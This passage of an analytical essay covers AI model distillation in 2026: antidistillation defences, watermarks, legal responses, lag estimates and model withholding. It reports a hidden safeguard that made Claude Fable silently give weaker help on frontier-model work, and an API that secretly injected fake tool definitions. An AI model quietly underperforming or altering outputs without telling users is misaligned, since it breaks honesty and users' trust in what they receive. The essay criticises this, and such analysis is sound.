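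A different safeguard drew the angriest reaction. The original system card, which Willison quotes, said that Fable would become less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, for example with building training infrastructure. Users would not see when this happened. The distillation classifier did notify users from the start, but some coverage, including Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* (2026), described the hidden safeguard as the distillation one.

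Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. But researchers with no plan to build a competing model could no longer be sure they were testing the real Fable. Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic apologised within days and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic had chosen the hidden version because it was quicker to build and produced fewer false positives. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to restrict such work and treats the secrecy as the mistake.

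### Answers that teach less

A developer can also alter a model's answers so that people can still use them but a student model learns less from them. This raises the same problem of trust, because the customer normally doesn't know which answers the developer has altered.

The best-known method is antidistillation sampling. As the teacher generates text, the method uses a small model in place of the student to estimate which next tokens would most harm a student trained on them, and makes those tokens somewhat more likely. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compared this with ordinary random sampling at settings that gave the teacher the same accuracy, and found that students learned much less from the altered text.

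In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of the researchers gave an example in which the teacher still solved 80% of the problems, while a student trained on the altered solutions scored about 45%, compared with 62% otherwise. Most of the solutions looked reasonable, but fragments of computer code sometimes appeared in answers to problems about schoolchildren's money, and a paying customer would see them too.

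Later work suggests that these results depend heavily on what the follower does. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had mostly tested such defences against a developer that asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. Under that assumption, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Small, realistic changes to the assumption reversed the conclusion that the defence works.

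Libon and colleagues propose that every test state how many requests the follower can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. Otherwise, they argue, a company or regulator could rely on a protection that would fail against a more capable opponent. They add that this false confidence could do more harm than having no defence, because it might discourage investment in a better one.

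Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defence on students that were then trained with reinforcement learning. They used three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the students almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. At the highest strength the student stayed behind, but mainly because its teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product. Their student had only half a billion parameters, so the exact trade-off could differ for a frontier model.

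Simpler alterations did no better in Jiang's tests. Jiang tried nine defences: rewording the answers at three strengths, replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones, limiting their length in two ways, and removing the reasoning. Jiang then tested each student on mathematics, programming and conversation, producing 27 scores. Only the mathematics score after the removal of reasoning fell sharply. The others stayed between 93% and 103% of the student's scores after training on unaltered answers.

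The most aggressive rewording raised the student model's mathematics score slightly, from 67.8% to 69.4%. When 30% of the answers the student trained on were wrong, its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 and its programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. The programming rise is probably chance, since it amounts to about four of the test's 164 problems. No developer could give customers that many wrong answers, and even that many did little to this student.

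Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient. The evidence for this is limited because Jiang compares each student with one trained on unaltered answers, not with the student before training. The student was already a capable model, so if the teacher had little to add to its programming skill, for example, no defence could have lowered its programming score much. The experiment also used two models from the same family. However, a real follower would filter or check the answers, which the one in the experiment did not do, so the defences might be less effective in practice.

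At least one company has tried to hinder distillation by altering what its service sends. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed that the company's API silently added fake tool definitions to some sessions, according to Libon and colleagues. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this reduced what student models learned.

### Watermarks

A watermark may later show which teacher's answers a student was trained on, though it does not prevent the training. The teacher's software uses a secret key to favour certain tokens, too slightly for a reader to notice. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same bias, and the teacher's owner can look for it in the student's answers.

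For example, suppose the key marks half of the possible tokens at each position. Text from an unrelated model would contain about 50% marked tokens. If the student chose marked tokens 52% of the time, 10,000 tokens would be enough to detect the difference. If the tokens are independent, the percentage of marked tokens in a sample of that size has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The difference would therefore be four standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in 30,000 samples.

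*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, an online summary of research on one such scheme, reports very reliable detection with almost no false alarms. It also lists conditions that still need testing. An important one is whether the mark survives further fine-tuning, since a frontier follower will do a lot of further training.

Watermarks barely affect users, and they could provide evidence that a student was trained on a teacher's outputs. Most public accusations lack this evidence and rely on queries instead. Watermarks would work best against open-weight students, because anyone can generate as much text from these models as a test requires. But a positive result would not prove that the student's developer had queried the teacher, because the developer could have collected watermarked text that other people published online. The teacher's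 owner would need to show that the watermark was stronger than ordinary web data could explain, and would then need some way to act on the finding.

### Accounts, identity checks and shared warnings

A developer can also try to restrict distillers' access by checking customers' identities, limiting their requests and closing suspicious accounts. Limits on each account do little against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which many ordinary users exceed. The developer therefore has to find links between accounts, which requires storing information about all its customers.

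Stricter identity checks would make each new account more expensive, but they would burden honest customers, especially individuals and small companies in countries where documents are hard to verify. They also can't stop a follower from buying conversations that legitimate customers have already had.

One company's investigation can help others, because the same operators often target several developers. OpenAI shares signs of suspicious activity with other model providers and gave the details of the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. Toner recommended this kind of cooperation to the Senate committee because threat information and help with monitoring also counter other misuse, such as cyberattacks. Measures that work only against distillation could divert resources from countering those threats. She also warned that companies must not use concern for their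 intellectual property as an excuse not to tell governments and the public about risks.

Sharing warnings about suspected distillers does little harm to ordinary users unless a warning is wrong. A customer that one company wrongly identifies as a distiller could lose access to several services at once, so a shared warning should probably lead to an investigation rather than directly to a ban.

### Whether higher costs are enough

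None of these measures reliably prevents distillation, but several make it slower or more expensive. *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026), from the research organisation RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they substantially raise its cost or lower the quality of the resulting models. Broader policy may also be needed.

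The costs estimated earlier support RAND's argument as it applies to large companies. If protections forced a follower to buy ten times as much output to get the same amount of useful data, the $5 million bill for 100 billion tokens would become $50 million. A company trying to compete at the frontier might still find that cheaper than the research and computing it would otherwise need.

The best reply is that a protection can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change every follower's decision. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND publication, models actors who weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware and methods improve, so more actors find the capability worth pursuing. A protection that raises the cost delays some of them. For example, a small group that could pay $200,000 for a dataset might be unable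 to pay $2 million.

The length of the delay depends on how quickly other costs are falling. If a protection multiplies the total cost of reaching a capability by m, and that cost falls by a factor of g each year, a follower with a fixed budget has to wait:

delay in years = ln m / ln g

If a follower's total cost fell about sixfold each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for training compute, doubling that cost would delay the follower by a little under five months. But a protection raises only the cost of getting the teacher's answers. If a follower planned to spend $100 million, including $5 million on answers, making those answers ten times as expensive would raise the total to $145 million and delay the follower by about two and a half months.

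These numbers are illustrative, and a follower that can increase its budget need not wait at all. Extra cost therefore seems more useful for keeping a dangerous capability away from many small actors than for holding back a few rich competitors. But even a short delay counts in favour of the milder measures, because withholding a model also only delays followers. If a delay of a few months is worth having when a developer keeps a model from everyone, it is also worth having when most customers can use the model.

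### What the law covers

Existing intellectual property law covers distillation poorly, though politicians and companies often call it theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains why under American law. Copyright could protect a model's software, but distillation doesn't copy the software. Copyright doesn't protect the model's answers unless a human contributed enough to count as an author. Patents protect particular inventions, and a student model can learn from a teacher's answers without using any method the owner has patented.

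Trade secret law requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had recovered full reasoning traces from Claude, and OpenAI described a campaign that tried to do the same with its models. The trade secret argument is therefore probably stronger than it was in July, at least for hidden reasoning, and companies' current efforts to protect that reasoning could help them in court.

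Terms of use are a simpler basis for action. They often forbid customers to train competing models, so the developer can close an account and may be able to sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit is of little use against someone using a false name or a company that American courts can't easily reach. Developers also seldom enforced these terms before the recent Chinese cases, according to Interconnects, and Lambert calls distillation from closed APIs a longstanding grey area.

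Breaking the terms of use is generally not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law concerns whether people may access certain information, not why they want it. Sokhansanj thinks the law could apply if a company cuts off a distiller who then returns with false accounts or someone else's credentials. He therefore wants the government to act against fraudulent access but not against distillation itself. He argues that new property rights in a model's answers would mainly protect leading developers from competition, though they themselves learned from public research and other people's writing.

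In 2026 the American government mostly issued warnings and offered to share information, as in the White House memo of April and the joint advisory of September. Companies that share information about customers also need to avoid breaking competition law. Sokhansanj suggests official guidance based on an existing exemption for cybersecurity information. The exemption was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it.

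Congress has considered stronger measures. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions, but the bill was still a proposal in July. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research group IAPS, recommends that the government consider putting the companies responsible on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. It also suggests examining sanctions under a 2022 intellectual property law and developing industry-wide minimum standards for defences. Sanctions could make distillation riskier for a company in a way that a classifier cannot, by threatening its access to chips or foreign customers. Sokhansanj expects them to work better as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

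## How far followers lag, and how withholding changes the lag

A developer that doubts its safeguards can keep a new model inside the company, where outsiders can't query it. How much this delays followers depends on when they could otherwise have started distilling the model and how soon they would have caught up without distilling it.

### A simple model of the delay

The calculation below uses assumed values for illustration. Suppose a leading developer finishes a model with capability C and keeps it private for a holding period of w months. After the release, a follower needs p months to collect the model's answers and train a student on them, and the student ends up d points below C. The leader improves by g points a month throughout.

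A follower's lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. The follower reaches the level C − d when w + p months have passed since the leader finished its model. If the leader improved steadily, it passed that level d/g months before finishing, so the lag is w + p + d/g months.

The follower can also catch up without this teacher, through its own research, published methods and other models. If that would leave it L₀ months behind, it can take whichever route is quicker:

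lag = min(L₀, w + p + d/g)

A reasonable value for g is 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year, which is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures on its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI suggests that a follower's new training run might take three months, so p is set to 3. Nobody has measured d well on this index, so 3 points is an assumption. That shortfall equals 2.4 months of the leader's progress, which makes the lag 5.4 months with no holding period. If the leader holds the model for two months, the lag rises to 7.4 months.

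If the follower would be nine months behind without the teacher, withholding the model beyond 3.6 months gains the leader no more time, because the follower would catch up sooner by other means than by distilling it. The table shows how the results change when one assumption varies at a time. All figures are in months, and L₀ is 9 except in the last row.

| Case | Lag with no holding period | Lag with a two-month holding period | Longest holding period that still adds delay |
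|---|---|---|---|
| Values above | 5.4 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Follower trains faster (p = 1) | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Student is weaker (d = 6) | 7.8 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Leader improves faster (g = 2.5) | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Follower is stronger on its own (L₀ = 6) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

Withholding works best against a follower that distils quickly but makes slow progress on its own. If a follower would be only six months behind without distilling, withholding a model for more than about 18 days doesn't increase the lag any further.

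The right value of p depends on what the follower already has. Epoch AI's three-month figure covers the training run but not the experiments needed to find out what works, and companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. But a follower that has already pre-trained a model, and adds the teacher's answers near the end of training, could need much less than three months.

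L₀ is harder to estimate because nobody sees what a follower would have done without a teacher. In one example from Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several AI companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute, but some of them may have trained on o1's outputs and so may not have caught up independently.

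A faster leader shortens the lag in months but leaves the follower further behind in points. By the time the student is ready, the leader has improved by g(w + p) points, so the student trails the leader's newest work by d + g(w + p). With the original values, this gap is 6.75 points without a holding period and 9.25 with two months of holding. If the leader improves twice as fast, the gaps become 10.5 and 15.5 points, and each month of holding adds 2.5 points instead of 1.25.

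The true value of g may have risen recently. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Capabilities Index, higher than projected from the trend before GPT-6 Astra. A single record score does not establish a new trend.

### When the student lands on the previous level

In the same model, a distilled student scores the same as the leader's previous model when d equals the step between generations. Suppose the leader finishes a model that scores 150, then one that scores 155. A student trained from the second will score 150 if d is 5. If d is 3, it will score 152 and beat the first. Holding the teacher back changes only when the student reaches its score.

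By that date, the frontier may have moved again. Without a holding period, the student is ready three months after the leader finishes the 155-point model and one month before it finishes the 160-point model. A student that scores 150 is therefore one generation behind for a month and two generations behind after that. If the leader holds each model for two months, the student arrives in month five, when the leader is already using the 160-point model privately. Customers don't get that model until month six, so until then the student looks only one generation behind to them.

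### What public release dates leave out

Outsiders usually measure the lag between public releases. If the leader always holds its models for the same time, this measure leaves out the holding period. With a two-month holding period and the original values, the leader reaches the student's level 2.4 months before it finishes the teacher, and the public gets that level two months after the leader does. The student arrives five months after the leader finishes the teacher, so the true lag is 7.4 months, but the lag between public releases is still 5.4 months.

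A change of policy does affect the public lag for a while. If the leader released its earlier models immediately and then started holding new ones for two months, the first public lag after the change would be 7.4 months. It would fall back to 5.4 once every model had been held for the same time, although the follower would be no closer to the leader than before. Someone comparing public lags over several years could wrongly conclude that withholding had stopped working.

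### The first comparable teacher

One company can't set the holding period alone if a competitor has a similar model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 7, 2026, mainly because of its cyber capabilities. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview's first result on a simulated network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for testing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute has seen.

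For a follower that could learn as much from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's restriction therefore added at most 16 days, however long it lasted. In the model, a holding period of 16 days raises the lag from 5.4 months to about 5.9. Two models with matching results on one network may still differ in other subjects, and GPT-5.5's safeguards may have blocked some of the answers a follower wanted, so the effective holding period can differ from one skill to another.

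A competitor's model can shorten a follower's lag even if it is somewhat weaker than the leader's. If the leader holds its model for two months and a competitor immediately releases one that is 2 points worse, a student of the competitor's model would be ready after three months and would be 5 points below the leader's model. Its lag would be 3 + 5/1.25, or 7.0 months, compared with 7.4 months if the follower waited for the leader's model. More generally, a teacher released t months earlier gives the follower a shorter lag if it is weaker by less than g × t points, which is 2.5 points in this case.

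### Lags measured over many tests

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can test an open-weight model. In one analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, with a gap of about 7 points on its index. In a later analysis of models since January 2026, it found that the average gap was four months and 8 points.

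At 1.25 points a month, an 8-point gap should equal a lag of 6.4 months, not four. The frontier may have moved faster than that during the period, and the uneven timing of releases could also explain part of the difference. In the example above, the leader's first model to match or beat the student's score of 152 is its 155-point model. Counting back to that release gives a shorter lag than if the leader had improved smoothly and passed 152 earlier.

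Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts in this way. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts old and new models on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, he takes the day its weights became public and counts back to the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release, in days |
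|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The table shows lags on the day of release, and they grow until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. An average over time, such as Epoch AI's, will therefore tend to be longer than the lags in the table.

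Kimi K3's lag depends on which dates are used. Moonshot planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. July 27 is 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. But Moonshot had already released K3 itself on July 16, which would make the lag 84 days. If Mythos Preview had reached the same score by April 7, when Anthropic restricted it, the lag behind the best existing model would have been at least 111 days, counting to July 27. Raschka leaves restricted models out and notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

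Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, which also suggests that p can be shorter than three months. If Moonshot distilled the model from Fable 5.1, it must have collected the answers, trained on them and prepared the release in about two months. Raschka's comparison doesn't show that Moonshot distilled Fable 5.1, and the company could have matched it through its own work or by distilling an older model.

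Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag by task length instead of an overall score. It used data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. The length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

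If both rates continued, the open models would overtake the closed ones in about 11 months. That is a reason to be cautious about the fitted rates, because a follower that relied on distillation should slow down as it approached its teachers, and a short period of rapid catching up is weak evidence of later progress. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

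Mozilla's comparison assumes that users can run the best open model on somebody's servers. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone without a data centre therefore lags by much more than four months, unless they can rent one.

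The choice of tests matters when comparing models over longer periods. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it is a mistake to compare all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. For example, if an open and a closed model can both solve nearly every problem in an old test, the test won't show any difference between them on harder work. Raschka's common scale makes it easier to compare models over time, but the result still depends on how the index joins old tests to new ones.

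### Lags in cybersecurity

Followers seem further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities or breaking cryptography, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

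AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when new. The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, but not to every strong one.

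AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have narrowed substantially, but AISI places less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. When a model stops partway through an attack, AISI also can't tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, though, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

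Epoch AI's separate index of cyber tests gives a lag near the top of AISI's range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long with the same reliability. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, at which rate the same lead would mean tasks only about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long.

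Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 within weeks but fell well short of the frontier. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate how far behind K3 was.

### Why these lags don't isolate distillation

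These figures compare finished models, and distillation is only one reason they differ. Their developers also have different researchers, priorities and amounts of compute. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64, but we can't attribute the difference to Chinese distillation of American models. Amazon may have used distillation too, and may have aimed for a cheaper or more specialised product.

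To measure the effect of distillation, we would need to know L₀, the lag the same company would have had without the teacher. No published comparison includes a version of Kimi or GLM trained without outputs from closed models. A follower that distils heavily could still have a lag of L₀, if it would have reached the same level just as quickly by other means.

Comparing how far followers lag on general and cyber tests seems to offer a way around this problem. Closed models' safeguards often block cyber requests, so followers may find it harder to learn cyber skills from them than mathematics or ordinary programming. If distillation is important, followers should then be further behind on cyber tests than on general ones, as they seem to be. The Decoder similarly suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results lend support to the accusations that Moonshot distilled American models.

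However, a follower that did no distillation could have the same weakness. Cyber tests often involve long tasks, and to train a model for them, a developer has to build realistic practice environments and run a lot of reinforcement learning. A company with less compute may be behind on such tasks whether or not it has a teacher model. Moonshot may also have focused on products unrelated to hacking.

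The drop in AISI's estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 months has the same problem. Chinese companies were running large distillation campaigns during that time, but they were also improving their own methods. AISI based the newer figure mainly on two models, so a single strong release could account for part of the drop.

The lag of open-weight models also depends on who publishes weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta has stepped back from its commitment to open models. If the strongest follower stopped publishing its weights, the measured lag would grow even though the follower was no further behind. Closed followers, such as an American company that distils a competitor's model for its own service, don't appear in these figures.

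Restricted models could provide a better test. If only one company had a capability and kept it private, followers that depended on distillation should catch up more slowly on that capability than on others. The restriction of Mythos Preview was a poor test of this, because OpenAI released a comparable cyber model 16 days later.

### How far internal models lead public ones

There is no comparable measurement of the gap between the best internal models and the best public ones. The only direct estimate is a guess in *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, that the gap will be 3 to 6 months. Open-weight models trail public ones by 3 or 4 months, so if the guess is right, they would trail the best internal models by about 6 to 10 months.

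The start of a holding period can be hard to identify. A company may train a model in stages, use an early version internally, and keep updating it before and after release. If the company spends two months on safety tests and further training, the version it releases may be better than the one its staff first used, in which case part of the apparent holding period was needed to make the released version.

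The forum post gives reasons to expect the gap to grow. Stronger models will need more safety testing and stronger safeguards, and governments may take a larger part in release decisions. But companies also want revenue, which pushes them to release models sooner. The author thinks there is perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models will be the last generation that almost anyone can buy.

The same delay matters more if AI progress speeds up. The post uses projections from the AI Futures model, which forecasts how much AI will accelerate software research. In June 2028, the best internal model would make this research 2.8 times as fast, and a public model three months behind would make it about twice as fast. By February 2029, with the same three-month delay, the speedups would be 84 times and 9 times. The internal model's speedup would then be more than nine times the public model's, up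 from 1.4 times in June 2028. These projections are very uncertain, and the post says they probably overstate the gap because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less than software research.

A reader of the post objected that companies need to release better models to keep their revenue growing. Another replied that companies could keep the largest model private and sell smaller models improved through distillation and further training. A follower could still distil those smaller models. In the simple model above, selling only a student that is 3 points weaker than the private teacher has the same effect on the follower's lag as holding the teacher for another 2.4 months. The company would meanwhile earn money from the student.

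### Forecasts of when capabilities spread

Officials have used measured lags to forecast when dangerous capabilities will reach open models. In June 2026, AISI official Andrew Strait said open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Figueiredo also reports that open models were expected to catch up with the cyber capabilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber.

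The forecast window, five to seven months after the restriction of Mythos Preview, ran from early September to early November 2026. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cyber tests as the top closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Those models would date from late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The forecast therefore seems to have been roughly right, though the dates are too imprecise to confirm that an open model had matched either of those models.

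Open models could do serious work by then. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in November in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a newer forecast in December, after AISI tested OpenAI models on a hardened network called Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said open-weight models lag by 4 to 6 months and would probably reach capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

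This forecast should hold unless the lag becomes much longer than in the past. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a lag of 4 to 6 months gives a date between early January and early March 2027. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the December results, so the same lag gives mid-March to mid-May. Even a lag of ten months, the longest that AISI measured for 2025, would give early July for GPT-6 Astra and mid-September for GPT-6.2 Astra, which are both still in 2027.

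The lag could become longer for hacking. AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards disabled, but a follower with an ordinary account gets the safeguarded version. The follower may learn to program and plan from Astra but get few examples of hacking, and would have to develop the rest of that skill itself. AISI also warned that its earlier lag estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

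The forecast is also limited to performance under similar conditions. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. An open model could match Astra on Zero Energy and still fail against a capable security team.

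*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how internal and public models might diverge. In its scenario, an American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and about six months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. OpenBrain first keeps a model called Agent-1 internal and uses it to speed up its own research. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026 because several competing models, including one with open weights, have caught up with its previous public model.

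In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release the next model, Agent-2. It cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on internal research. A month later, Chinese spies steal the weights. DeepCent now has the full capability of Agent-2 without collecting answers or training a student, so its lag falls to about a month. It still has to get the model running efficiently, and it has far less compute than OpenBrain.

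OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, also stays inside the company. Agent-1 made training methods improve 1.5 times as fast, and Agent-3 makes them improve four times as fast. A comparison of public models would miss most of this speedup, because the best models OpenBrain sells are still Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it. *AI 2027* is a scenario, not a measurement, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are much less certain about what happens after 2026.

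Epoch AI also thinks frontier companies could pull ahead by running more of the best models on their own research. In April 2026, it called the benefit noticeable but not yet game-changing. Compute could widen the gap further. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

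Other changes would bring the dates forward. Chinese companies could get more compute by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or, in the longer run, using better domestic chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about later years. Followers could also gain a capability much sooner through stolen weights or a careless public release, and a forecast based on average lags would not predict either event.

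## Frontier models held back in 2026 and the reasons given

Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld finished models from the public in 2026. Neither said it did so to stop competitors from distilling them, though either may have had that motive. Evidence for it therefore has to come mostly from what the companies released, when, and to whom.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before announcing the model, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). A data leak revealed the model's existence in March (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). On April 7 Anthropic offered it, for cybersecurity only, to selected organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. WaveSpeed, an AI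 vendor, names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, they are one new model with the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release it, but that it eventually wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale" (quoted by WaveSpeed).

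The length of the holding period therefore depends on what one counts. The hold on Mythos Preview never ended. Fable 5, the first public model of its class, was released 105 days after February 24, and outsiders could see only the last 63 of those days. Some of that time went into further training, since the February version was early and Fable 5 was a new model.

Customers then had Fable 5 for only three days. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, an order that Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates to June 12. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. In a notice quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the company said the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other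 public models could also find.

By September 1, Anthropic had made Fable 5.1 generally available but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The suspension also weakens the claim that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, because customers could not query Fable 5 for part of the 37 days between the two releases.

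### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic attributed the April restriction largely to Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills. In its tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because this skill can be used both to repair software and to break into it, Anthropic gave defenders a head start. Defenders can have little time even when a flaw is already public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows.

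The decision was discretionary. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, did not require it. The company also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. Its overview of the decision doesn't mention distillation, computing capacity or revenue. But the word "largely" in Anthropic's explanation leaves room for other reasons, and outsiders have no written rule to check the decision against.

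Anthropic came closest to giving distillation as a motive in June, when it explained why Fable 5 limits help with building frontier models. It worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic used this argument to justify a safeguard on requests for technical help, not to justify withholding a model. However, it was quoting its own risk report from February, so it already held this view when it restricted Mythos Preview in April. Distillation also speeds up other developers, so the concern could have carried some weight in that decision even though Anthropic didn't list it.

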